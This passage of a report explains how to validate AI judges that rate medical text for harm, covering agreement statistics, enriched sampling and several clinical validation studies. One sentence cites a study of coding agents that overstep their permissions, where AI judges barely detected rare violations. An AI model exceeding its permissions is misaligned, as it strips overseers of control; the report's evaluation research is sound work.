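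### Settling disputes or keeping them

The rule for settling disagreements can change the measured harm rate. Suppose two doctors read 1,000 notes and each flags 50 as harmful, but only 30 notes are flagged by both. If a note counts as harmful only when both doctors flag it, the rate is 3%. If one flag is enough, it is 7%. *Tiny Moves* used the stricter rule for errors. When used for safety, that rule can miss a real danger that only one doctor noticed.

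A majority vote has the same weakness. Two doctors who miss the interaction between warfarin and the new antibiotic would outvote a third who spots it. Discussion would probably settle that dispute, because the third doctor can point to the drug list. Raters would do better to work alone first and then review their disagreements with the record in front of them. A senior clinician can decide the remaining cases, as in the CREOLA study.

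A single label for each note is useful because a hospital must either release the note or hold it back, and sensitivity and specificity can only be calculated if every note counts as harmful or safe. Combining several ratings also reduces the effect of random mistakes. If most of the disagreement comes from haste or inattention, the majority rating will usually be closer to the truth than any one doctor's.

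The case for keeping every rating is strongest when more than one answer is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that forcing raters to choose a single answer can hide what they think. A doctor and an AI judge may both find "harmful" and "safe" defensible for the same note, yet appear to disagree because each can give only one label and they choose different ones. The paper recommends letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

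One study tested five commercial models as judges of toxic online comments. The usual method, which compares each judge with a single label per comment, selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one chosen when several reasonable answers were allowed. Judging toxicity depends more on personal and cultural views than judging whether an allergy is missing, so the effect may be smaller for well-defined medical errors.

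A single label can also make a judge look better than people. If three doctors rate a note 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, the middle rating is 3. A judge that gives a 3 matches this reference exactly, while the doctor who gave a 4 agrees with neither colleague. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, using ratings of computer code and its documentation. They compared each human rater with the combined rating of the others, much as studies usually compare a judge with a panel. On this fairer comparison, the best judges from three earlier studies all scored below the human raters overall.

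Evaluators can use both approaches if they store every rating along with the final decision. They can then calculate a harm rate from the decisions and use the individual ratings to check how the metric performs on disputed notes. Publishing only the majority label makes that check impossible.

### Finding enough harmful outputs

Serious errors may be so rare that a random sample contains very few. At the CREOLA study's rate of 1.47%, finding 100 hallucinated sentences would take about 6,800 randomly chosen sentences, or about 235 notes as long as those in the study. Major hallucinations occurred at a rate of 0.65%, so finding 100 of them would take about 15,500 sentences.

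Chen and colleagues also tested a hallucination detector, but their sample of 100 question summaries contained only 10 hallucinations, too few to measure the detector's sensitivity precisely. They reported a sensitivity of 65%, but this was an average of the detector's success rates on summaries with and without hallucinations. The other published figures imply that it caught 3 of the 10, a sensitivity of 30% as this report uses the term. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%. If the detector had caught 30 of 100 hallucinations, the range would be 22% to 40%.

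An enriched sample deliberately includes more of the outputs that are likely to be harmful. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 discharge notes and a metric flags 1,350 of them. Doctors rate half of the flagged notes and a tenth of the others, choosing at random within each group:

| | All notes | Notes rated | Rated harmful | Each rated note represents | Estimated harmful notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
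| Flagged | 1,350 | 675 | 200 | 2 notes | 400 |
| Unflagged | 8,650 | 865 | 10 | 10 notes | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,540 | 210 | | 500 |

The doctors read 1,540 notes and find 210 harmful ones. At a prevalence of 5%, they would have to read about 4,200 randomly chosen notes to find as many. But flagged notes are overrepresented in their sample, so the raw results overstate both the harm rate, at 13.6% (210 of 1,540), and the sensitivity, at 95% (200 of 210). Weighting each rated note by the number of notes it represents gives the correct harm rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 80% (400 of 500).

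The estimate of 100 missed notes is uncertain because it rests on only 10 that the doctors found among the unflagged notes. Chance could easily have produced 5 or 18, so the metric's true sensitivity could lie between about 69% and 89%. Reading more unflagged notes would narrow this range, even though most of them would be safe.

If a hospital has doctors read only the flagged notes, their ratings will show how many flags are false but not how many harmful notes the metric missed. A metric that caught 400 of 500 harmful notes would look the same as one that caught 400 of 4,000.

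Reweighting works only if evaluators know how likely each output was to enter the sample. Chatrath and colleagues balanced their cases so that easy answers would not dominate, and warn that the mix does not show how common each outcome is in practice. The same applies to the PDSQI-9 summaries, some of which contained deliberate errors. Evaluators can use such samples to test a rating form or a metric, but not to estimate how often a system causes harm.

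## Measuring agreement between the metric and the experts

Once experts have rated a set of outputs, evaluators can compare the experts' ratings with the metric's results on the same outputs. Several statistics summarise this comparison, and they can suggest very different levels of agreement for the same data, especially when harm is rare.

### Pass-or-fail verdicts

Suppose doctors call 20 of 1,000 discharge notes harmful. A metric flags 10 of those 20, and it also flags 10 safe notes.

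**Percentage agreement** is the share of notes on which the metric and the doctors reach the same verdict. They agree on 10 harmful notes and 970 safe ones, so agreement is 98%. But a program that never flagged anything would also reach 98%.

**Cohen's kappa** measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (a − e) ÷ (1 − e)

Here a is the observed agreement, and e is the agreement expected if the doctors and the metric kept their flag rates but picked notes independently. Each flags 2% of notes, so e = 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608, and kappa is 0.0192 ÷ 0.0392 = 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

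**Gwet's AC1** has the same form but a different chance term:

AC1 = (a − g) ÷ (1 − g), where g = 2p(1 − p)

Here p is the average of the two flag rates. Gwet assumed that raters guess on only some items and that lopsided ratings indicate little guessing. With p = 0.02, g is only 0.0392, and AC1 is 0.9408 ÷ 0.9608 = 0.98.

Here is the same metric (second row) beside three other invented ones:

| Harmful notes found, of 20 | False alarms | Agreement | AC1 | Kappa |
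|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98% | 0.98 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 20 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.66 |

Agreement is the same for metrics that find none, half or all of the harmful notes. AC1 is nearly the same for all three, and at four decimal places it is slightly higher for the metric that finds none. Kappa is clearly lower for that metric, but it is 0.66 for both the one that finds half and the one that finds all. Evaluators therefore need to report sensitivity for serious harm separately, along with the number of false alarms.

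*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends the average of sensitivity and specificity, which does not depend on how common harm is. This improves on plain agreement but still combines misses and false alarms into one number. The original metric scores about 74.5%, as would a metric with 90% sensitivity and 59% specificity.

### The dispute over kappa and AC1

Statisticians disagree about what to do when agreement is high and kappa is low. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call this a paradox and recommend always using AC1. In their example, three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials as randomising either individuals or whole communities. Agreement was 84% and AC1 was 0.88, but kappa was 0.04.

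However, the low kappa reflects a real problem. One evaluator applied the "community" label four times, another never used it, and the third applied it six times. The published figures imply that only one trial received the label from two evaluators. Although they agreed about the common category, they hardly agreed at all about the rare one, which in safety work is usually the harmful one.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, show that AC1 can be high even when two raters disagree as much as their labelling rates allow. If each rater labels 90% of cases positive and they never both label the same case negative, they still agree on 80% of cases. AC1 is then 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. Vach and Gerke point out that g, the term AC1 uses to correct for chance, is the rate of disagreement expected by chance, not agreement, which is why AC1 rises as one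 category becomes rarer.

Recent AI studies often treat a low kappa as a statistical side effect of skewed labels. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement and AC1 instead of kappa because its labels are skewed. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their permissions, found kappas near or below zero for some AI judges on rare violations and attributes them largely to that rarity. Rarity may explain the low kappas, but a handful of violations is too few to show that a judge can detect them.

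Kappa also changes with the proportion of harmful notes. The metric in the first section of this report had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 5% of the notes were harmful. Its kappa was 0.39 and its AC1 was 0.87. If half the notes had been harmful, both would have been 0.70 with the same sensitivity and specificity.

Agreement statistics from an enriched sample don't carry over to everyday use unless evaluators reweight the results. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) had a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee check an AI jury's ratings of 640 answers to eye questions. The researchers enriched the sample by choosing answers so that the jury had rated about half of them inaccurate.

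### Uncertainty in the sensitivity

A sensitivity figure can be very uncertain even in a large study, because only the harmful outputs count towards it. If 20 of 1,000 notes are harmful and a metric finds 18 of them, its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%. This interval is calculated with Wilson's formula, which suits small samples, because the simpler textbook formula would put the upper end at 103%.

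| Harmful notes found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |

Even if the metric misses none, a hospital needs at least 35 harmful notes for the lower end of the interval to reach 90%. At a prevalence of 2%, doctors would have to read about 1,750 randomly chosen notes to find that many. The interval also assumes the cases are independent. Twenty harmful sentences from five notes provide less information than twenty from different notes, so the true uncertainty would be larger.

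### Scores on a scale

Many AI judges return a score instead of a verdict, and evaluators then need other statistics:

| Statistic | What it measures | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | Agreement on ordered grades beyond chance, with larger gaps counting more | Whether the metric is too strict or too lenient |
| Intraclass correlation | The share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between outputs | A constant shift, if evaluators choose the "consistency" version |
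| Rank correlation | Whether the metric and the experts put outputs in the same order | Any shift or stretching of the scale |
| Mean absolute error | The average gap between the two scores, in points | The direction of errors, and rare large ones |

Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, with a weight applied to each gap between ratings. With quadratic weights, a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. This suits a severity scale, where confusing "minor" with "fatal" is worse than confusing "minor" with "moderate".

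Rank correlation can be perfect when every score is wrong. Suppose doctors and a metric score five notes out of 10:

| | Note 1 | Note 2 | Note 3 | Note 4 | Note 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Metric | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

The metric and the doctors put the notes in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1, but every score from the metric is two points too high. If the hospital releases only notes that score at least 6, it would hold back three notes using the doctors' scores and one using the metric's. The hospital could still use the metric to find which of several systems writes the best notes, provided the shift is the same for all of them.

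The mean absolute error of 2 reveals the problem, as does the "absolute agreement" version of the intraclass correlation, which is 0.74 here. The "consistency" version is 1 and does not reveal it. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, therefore say that a reported intraclass correlation is impossible to interpret without its settings. They also suggest reporting at least two statistics, which should support the same conclusion.

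Mean absolute error can be low even when a metric makes a serious mistake. If the metric matches the doctors exactly on 99 of 100 notes but gives 5 out of 5 to a dangerous note that they scored 1, the mean absolute error is only 0.04 points.

Developers often optimise rank correlation directly. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine many automated scores into one and judge the result by Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs of outputs that the metric and people order the same way, minus the share they order differently. Their best result for simplified sentences was 0.32, higher than any rival method they tried. Ignoring ties, the metric and people ordered about 66% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% for guessing.

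### Comparing the metric with another expert

None of these statistics has a natural pass mark. Researchers often use Landis and Koch's scale, on which a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and one above 0.80 is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their boundaries were arbitrary. On their scale, the kappa for the metric that missed half the harmful notes shows "moderate" agreement with the doctors. The same metric's AC1 would count as "almost perfect", but Vach and Gerke warn against applying the labels to AC1.

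Human-human agreement is a better yardstick because it reflects the difficulty of the task. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares each judge's kappa with the ten kappas between pairs of its five human annotators. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), a study of AI-written literature surveys, the average kappa was 0.65 between the judge and an expert and 0.70 between two experts. The comparison is fair only if the metric and the experts rate the same outputs and evaluators compare the metric with individual experts, not with their combined verdict. Poor experts set a low standard, which makes a metric look good.

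Whether a gap of 0.05 is acceptable depends on how much worse the metric is allowed to be. In a **non-inferiority test**, evaluators set this limit, called the margin, before they see the results. The metric passes only if the whole plausible range for its shortfall lies within the margin.

Suppose two doctors agree on 90% of notes, a doctor and the metric agree on 88%, and the hospital accepts a shortfall of up to 5 percentage points. In a small study, the true shortfall might plausibly be as large as 7 points, so the metric fails. In a larger study, the plausible range might be 0 to 4 points, so the metric passes. A conventional test might find "no significant difference" in the small study, but this would not show that the metric was good enough, because small studies often miss real differences.

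Similar comparisons exist in medical imaging. *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* measured how often two readers agreed when both used the standard set of scans, and how often they agreed when one used a shorter set. The difference shows how much agreement falls when one reader switches to the shorter set. *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients* used a related index to compare disagreement between AI and human heart measurements with disagreement among human measurements.

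### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a yes-or-no procedure:

1. At least three experts and the AI judge rate the same random sample of outputs. Between 50 and 100 outputs are usually enough.
2. Evaluators set one expert aside. For each output, they calculate how well the judge matches the remaining experts, and how well the excluded expert matches them.
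3. The judge earns a point when it matches at least as well as the excluded expert. The expert earns a point when the reverse is true, so both score on a tie. Dividing the points by the number of outputs gives each side an "advantage probability".
4. A statistical test checks whether the judge's probability exceeds the expert's probability minus a margin. The suggested margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
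5. Evaluators repeat steps 2 to 4 for every expert and correct for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half the experts.

Suppose doctors A and C call a note harmful, doctor B calls it safe, and the judge calls it harmful. With B set aside, the judge agrees with both remaining doctors and B agrees with neither, so only the judge gets a point. With A set aside, the judge and A both agree with C but not with B, so each gets a point.

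The margin compensates for the judge's lower cost, so it is largest where human raters are most expensive. For safety, this can make the test most lenient where mistakes do the most damage, since those are the outputs that experts rate. With margins above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset, and with margins below 0.05, nearly all failed. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that researchers can justify, including by the consequences of mistakes, and suggest a stricter pass mark for high-stakes uses.

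Rare harm is a more serious problem. If 2 of 100 notes are harmful and the doctors agree on all of them, a judge that never flags anything ties with every doctor on 98 notes. Its advantage probability is 0.98 against the doctor's 1, well within the margin of 0.2, so it passes. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose giving rare labels more weight. The judge would then fail, but the result would depend mostly on the two harmful notes. By their formula, the 100 notes would be only as informative as about eight equally weighted ones.

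*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the test that works when different experts rate different outputs. A program repeatedly draws a sample of outputs with three human ratings each, replaces one rating per output with the judge's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if, in about 95% of the samples, disagreement grows by no more than 10%. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, so a judge that never flagged anything should normally fail.

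Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, the models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations. On one set of images with known correct labels, 9 setups were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate setups passed. The test becomes unreliable when people hardly agree with one another. In simulations, even random answers could pass if human agreement was below 0.1, so the researchers recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

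### Why equal agreement does not justify replacement

Agreement with the experts that is as high as their agreement with one another is not enough to show that a metric can replace an expert if the metric's errors are systematic and the experts' errors are not.

Suppose 100 notes are harmful, and 20 of them contain a dangerous drug interaction. Each doctor misses 20% of harmful notes at random. The metric misses all 20 drug interactions and flags the other 80. Neither the doctors nor the metric flag any harmless notes. On the harmful notes, two doctors agree 68% of the time on average (0.8² + 0.2²). The metric and a doctor also agree 68% of the time, because they agree on 80% of the 80 notes the metric flags and 20% of the 20 it misses. Kappa would also be the same for both pairs, and with enough notes the metric would pass AltRA-Test.

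The consequences for patients are very different:

| Who decides | Drug interactions missed | Other harm missed | All harm missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The metric | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Majority of three doctors | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of two doctors and the metric | 36% | 4% | 10% |

If the metric replaces a single doctor, the overall miss rate stays at 20%, but the metric misses every drug interaction. Adding doctors would reduce the doctors' errors, but running the metric three times would not help because it would miss the same cases each time.

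Consistent verdicts do not rule out bias. A judge that always picked the first answer, for example, would be perfectly consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that AI judges could repeat their own verdicts almost perfectly while strongly favouring an answer because of its position.

Doctors also make systematic errors, and a metric that makes the same ones will look accurate. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect such errors, because human ratings are its only standard. The argument for replacing experts with the metric is strongest when evaluators have sorted the metric's misses by type and found no type it misses much more often than the experts do.

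### Splitting the results

An overall figure can also hide large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three AI judges on chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis. The judges' overall kappas were between 0.56 and 0.75, but their kappas for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A developer who saw only the overall figure could rely on a judge for the criterion on which it agreed least with the experts.

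In a set of news summaries that experts had rated on four criteria, Calderon and colleagues found that the small model Mistral-v3 had the highest advantage probability of six models, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' scores. It passed on just one criterion, consistency with the source article, which is the closest of the four to hallucination. The experts had given 89% of summaries a 5 for consistency, and Mistral-v3 also gave mostly 5s, so it passed more because bad summaries were rare than because it could identify them.

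Evaluators should also separate outputs on which the experts agreed from those on which they split. Suppose three doctors rate 200 notes and two metrics each match the majority on 170:

| | Doctors unanimous (160 notes) | Doctors split (40 notes) | All notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric A matches | 150 (94%) | 20 (50%) | 170 (85%) |
| Metric B matches | 136 (85%) | 34 (85%) | 170 (85%) |

Metric A makes 10 errors on notes that all three doctors judged the same way, and Metric B makes 24. Errors on these unanimous notes are more worrying, since a doctor would probably have avoided them. On the split notes, one doctor in three also disagreed with the majority, so a mismatch there may be defensible. The split notes still belong in the published results, because similar cases will come up in daily use.

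## What validation studies in medicine have found

In several medical studies, AI judges agreed with clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. Agreement was high when the judge answered a narrow question, such as whether a summary mentions a particular diagnosis, and much lower when it rated how good or risky an answer was.

### Narrow questions

In MedFactEval, a method for checking discharge summaries, the judge does little more than look for listed facts. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) asked senior doctors at Stanford to name, for each of 30 hospital stays, three facts that the summary had to contain, such as a new diagnosis or a follow-up appointment. Two AI systems each summarised all 30 stays. Seven physicians then decided whether each summary contained each of its three facts, and a jury of ten models did the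 same by majority vote.

On the first system's summaries, the jury's kappa with the physicians' majority was 0.81, while a single physician's kappa with the majority of the other six averaged 0.67. The jury easily passed the researchers' non-inferiority test, which had a margin of 0.10. On the second system's summaries, the jury's kappa was 0.75, only 0.02 higher than a single physician's. The plausible range for that difference ran from 0.11 below to 0.15 above, so the jury passed narrowly.

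The physicians checked only the jury's judgements of whether a fact was present. The jury also checked for statements that contradicted the listed facts, such as a note denying a listed penicillin allergy. Reported contradiction rates ranged from 10% to 25%, depending on the system, but the researchers did not compare these verdicts with the panel's. As with any rubric, omitting a fact that nobody listed does not affect the score.

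VeriFact, the claim-by-claim checker described earlier, also did well. Genovese and colleagues report that it matched the clinicians' combined verdict on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of smaller claims. The clinicians agreed with one another on 66.6% to 88.5% of statements, depending on how the text was split. The comparison somewhat favours VeriFact, because the clinicians were compared with one another rather than with a combined verdict.

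Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested an LLM judge on 1,285 real messages that 112 patients sent about their operations to a chatbot at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Two physicians sorted each exchange into one of four classes, according to whether the message was within the chatbot's remit and whether the chatbot handled it properly. A third physician helped settle disagreements when necessary. The judge followed the same decision rules, could consult approved medical guidance, and chose the same class as the physicians 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.852).

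The physicians considered 357 of the chatbot's responses wrong. The judge flagged 322 of these, a sensitivity of 90.2%, and passed the other 35 as correct. (The paper reports a sensitivity of 94.6% because it treats correct responses as the positive class.) The judge also flagged 50 of the 928 correct responses, half of them because it rated the answer incomplete or too vague. The judge's estimate of the chatbot's error rate was 28.9%, close to the physicians' 27.8%, because the misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

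A "wrong" response could be anything from dangerous advice to an unnecessary refusal, so it is unclear how many of the judge's 35 misses were dangerous. The judge may have missed some because it had the same knowledge gaps as the chatbot, since both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Ratings of quality and risk

Some AI judges have also come close to experts on rating scales. Croxford and colleagues, who developed the PDSQI-9 form for rating summaries of patient records, later had OpenAI's o3-mini fill it in. The model took 22 seconds per summary, compared with ten minutes for a physician. Genovese and colleagues report that its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with clinicians' scores and a median difference of zero. If the sample included deliberately flawed summaries, as it did when the team tested the form, high agreement would have been easier to reach.

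Agreement is lower on less structured tasks. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had one model play users with conditions such as psychosis, mania or depression. Nine chatbots replied in 810 conversations, and an AI judge rated their behaviour from 1 to 10 for how concerning it was. To validate the judge, 27 clinicians provided 488 ratings of individual exchanges.

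The table compares these results with those for HealthBench and for MedHELM, a collection of medical tests for language models. The figures for both benchmarks come from *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

| Task | Statistic | AI and clinicians | Clinicians with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench criteria | Macro-F1 | 0.57 to 0.71 | 0.57 to 0.73 |
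| MedHELM answers | Intraclass correlation | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Chatbot replies to simulated vulnerable users | Correlation | 0.49 | 0.41 |

In each row, the AI's agreement with clinicians is similar to or slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another, but both levels of agreement are modest. A correlation of 0.49 leaves about three quarters of the variation in clinicians' ratings unexplained. An AI judge with this level of agreement can still be useful for comparing chatbots over hundreds of conversations, because random errors tend to average out, but it would be a poor guide to whether a particular reply harmed someone.

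Agreement was higher for whole conversations. A psychiatrist who co-wrote the study rated a third of them, and the intraclass correlation between those ratings and the AI judge's was 0.73. The correlation between two AI judges from different companies was higher, at 0.91. AI judges' ratings can therefore match each other more closely than they match a clinician's, so a second AI judge is a weak check on the first.

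### A calibrated jury in South Africa

Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, make the most detailed case for an AI jury. Panels of two specialists reviewed the records of 300 patients from public hospitals in South Africa and agreed on a diagnosis for each. The panels then scored an AI model's diagnosis of every patient against their own, and for 30 patients they also scored the ward doctors' diagnosis.

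This produced 330 scored diagnoses. The panels used four scales from 1 to 5:

- the diagnosis itself
- the differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's first symptoms
- the reasoning, which the ward doctors had not recorded
- safety, with low scores for diagnoses that could lead to harmful treatment

The jury consisted of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which were leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in mid-2025. Its score was the average of the three models' scores. The jury received the diagnosis to be scored, together with the panel's own diagnosis and reasoning, which it had to treat as correct. It did not see the full patient records, so it was comparing two answers rather than diagnosing the patient.

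The jury systematically scored diagnoses about a point lower than the panels did. To correct this, the researchers fitted a curve for each model and scale that converts the model's score into the expected panel score. If a model gives a 3 to diagnoses that the panels score 4 on average, its 3s become 4s. The researchers used isotonic regression, which allows a curve of any shape as long as it never falls, so a diagnosis with a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected score than one with a lower raw score. They tested the curves on diagnoses they had left out of the fitting.

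As a human comparison, second panels of specialists scored 30 of the AI models' diagnoses, using the same limited information as the jury. The table shows how well the jury and the second panels agreed with the first panels:

| Scale | Jury's average shortfall before calibration | Jury's weighted kappa before | Jury's weighted kappa after | Second panels' weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.89 points | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
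| Differential diagnosis | 1.27 points | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Reasoning | 0.99 points | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Safety | 0.93 points | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

Calibration removed the average shortfall on every scale. The jury then agreed with the first panels at least as well as the second panels did. But 30 diagnoses are too few for a firm comparison, and the second panels' kappa for safety could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.63.

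Calibration helped least with safety. It can correct a judge that is always too strict, but not improve its ability to tell dangerous diagnoses from safe ones. After calibration, the typical error on the safety scale was still 1.33 points out of a possible 4.

The jury was much better at ranking. The researchers compared how the jury and the panels ordered the eight highest-ranked sources of diagnoses. Kendall's tau was 0.78 before calibration and 0.82 after, which means about nine in ten pairs of sources were in the same order. Calibration made little difference because a uniform shift leaves the order unchanged.

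### Missed dangers in the South African study

The researchers also counted severe-risk errors, in which the first panel gave a diagnosis a safety score of 1 or 2 and another rater scored it at least three points higher. The jury made such an error on 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses, compared with 16.7% for the second panels. Rouillard and colleagues estimated a 96% probability that the jury's true rate is lower.

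The percentages are consistent with 4 errors among 95 dangerous diagnoses for the jury and 2 among 12 for the second panels. By Wilson's formula, the true error rates could plausibly be 2% to 10% for the jury and 5% to 45% for the panels.

The jury's strictness also helped it, because a rater who gives almost everything a low score will rarely call a dangerous diagnosis safe. The 4.2% error rate is for the jury's scores before calibration. Calibration raises the scores, so it could raise the error rate too. Rouillard and colleagues recommend the calibrated scores but do not give an error rate for them. A hospital might need calibrated scores to get accurate averages and raw scores to keep missed dangers low.

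Some of the disagreements were not caused by errors in the jury's scoring. In one case, the panel gave the AI model a low safety score for missing tuberculosis, although the model had listed it. In another, the panel was worried about how doctors would treat a stroke in a young patient, but the jury had not been given the patient's age.

### A German hospital's audit

Pakull and colleagues asked what would have changed at a German university hospital if an AI judge had replaced its expert panels. Their results, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, were much less favourable. They tested six open-weight models, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers. A German hospital can use these models most easily because European data protection law restricts the transfer of patient records to outside companies.

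The experts had already rated four sets of German texts:

- 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports
- 97 summaries of nursing records
- 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by a model
- 710 sections of letters explaining cancer test results to patients

Experts scored the first two sets on an adapted PDSQI-9 and picked the better summary in each pair on five criteria. Two oncologists marked errors in the letters, and a section counted as seriously wrong if either found a major or critical error.

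For each format, Pakull and colleagues chose one of the judges that had matched the experts best and calculated what would happen if it replaced them:

| Decision | Effect of replacing the experts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a criterion | 57.2% of rating categories changed | 48.5% to 64.8% |
| Better of two summaries | 41.7% of winners changed | 26.9% to 58.4% |
| Serious error present or not | 10% of serious errors missed | 5% to 18% |

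The 57.2% includes small changes, such as a 4 that became a 5, but the changes were systematic. On the report summaries, the judge scored succinctness 1.31 points too high, accuracy 0.66 points too high, and thoroughness 0.48 points too low. The inflated accuracy scores are the most worrying because they could lead a hospital to approve a system that makes factual errors.

In the pairs, the experts preferred the human-written summary 84.6% of the time and the model-written one 7.4% of the time, and the rest were ties. The judge chose the model-written summary 33.7% of the time and never declared a tie. All six judges leaned towards model-written text. One of them, Qwen3-235B, had generated the model-written summaries, but other judges favoured them even more. Pakull and colleagues therefore suspect that the judges share a bias towards the style of AI-written text, rather than a model favouring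 its own output.

The judges also changed their choice in 17% to 34% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries. MedGemma, a model with extra medical training, agreed with the experts 54% of the time when the human-written summary came first and 30% when it came second.

The 10% miss rate for serious errors is that of the most sensitive judge. The least sensitive, MedGemma with detailed rules, caught only 13% of serious errors. The most sensitive judge also had the lowest AC1 (0.52, against a median of about 0.84) because it raised many false alarms. A hospital that chose its judge by AC1 would therefore have rejected the one that missed the fewest serious errors.

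Better instructions did not solve these problems. Adding the rules used to train the human raters increased every judge's average scoring error. Adding examples improved scoring for most judges and helped all six with comparing pairs, but it made one judge much less sensitive to serious errors. Given the same instructions, the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B found 90% of serious errors, while a version that reasons before it answers found 62%.

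Pakull and colleagues also report that, in scores for single texts, judges diverged most from the experts where the experts were unanimous. This finding depends partly on the measure, which compared the spread of the judge's scores with the spread of the experts' scores. If all four experts give a 4, any other score is a complete mismatch, but if their scores range from 2 to 5, almost any score overlaps with them. The average error in points was slightly smaller on texts where experts agreed more. The result is still a concern because errors are hardest to excuse on texts where the experts were unanimous.

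### Judges that almost never abstain

The German language alone probably does not explain the audit's poor results. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) tested nine LLM judges on 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Five models had answered each question, usually with a word or a short term. Ten physicians rated all the answers to 200 of the questions. On these answers, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, while individual physicians averaged 0.709 with the consensus of the other nine.

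Both the physicians and the judges could label an answer "correct" or "incorrect", or abstain if they lacked the expertise to decide. Their use of that option differed greatly:

| | Abstained on the easiest questions | Abstained on the hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

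Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini agreed most closely with the physicians and abstained on none of the 19,000 answers. Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most 0.51% of answers. The two that abstained more often were the smallest and least accurate, and their abstentions rose little or not at all with difficulty.

A model might be accurate enough to judge every answer without abstaining, but Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' consensus on about 12% of answers, and its output didn't indicate which ones. When a physician abstains, a hospital knows it needs another opinion. The hospital would need some other signal with these judges, and Philipp and colleagues did not test whether having the models abstain more often would identify likely errors.

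### When a jury helps

Adding more judges to compensate for an unreliable one has had mixed results. In the MedFactEval study, the jury of ten agreed with the physicians better than most of its members did. In the German flashcard study, the best of many five-model juries had a kappa of 0.695, practically the same as Gemini 3 Flash alone. The German hospital audit found no clear benefit from a vote of three. In Croxford and colleagues' study, the best single judges were more reliable than the juries.

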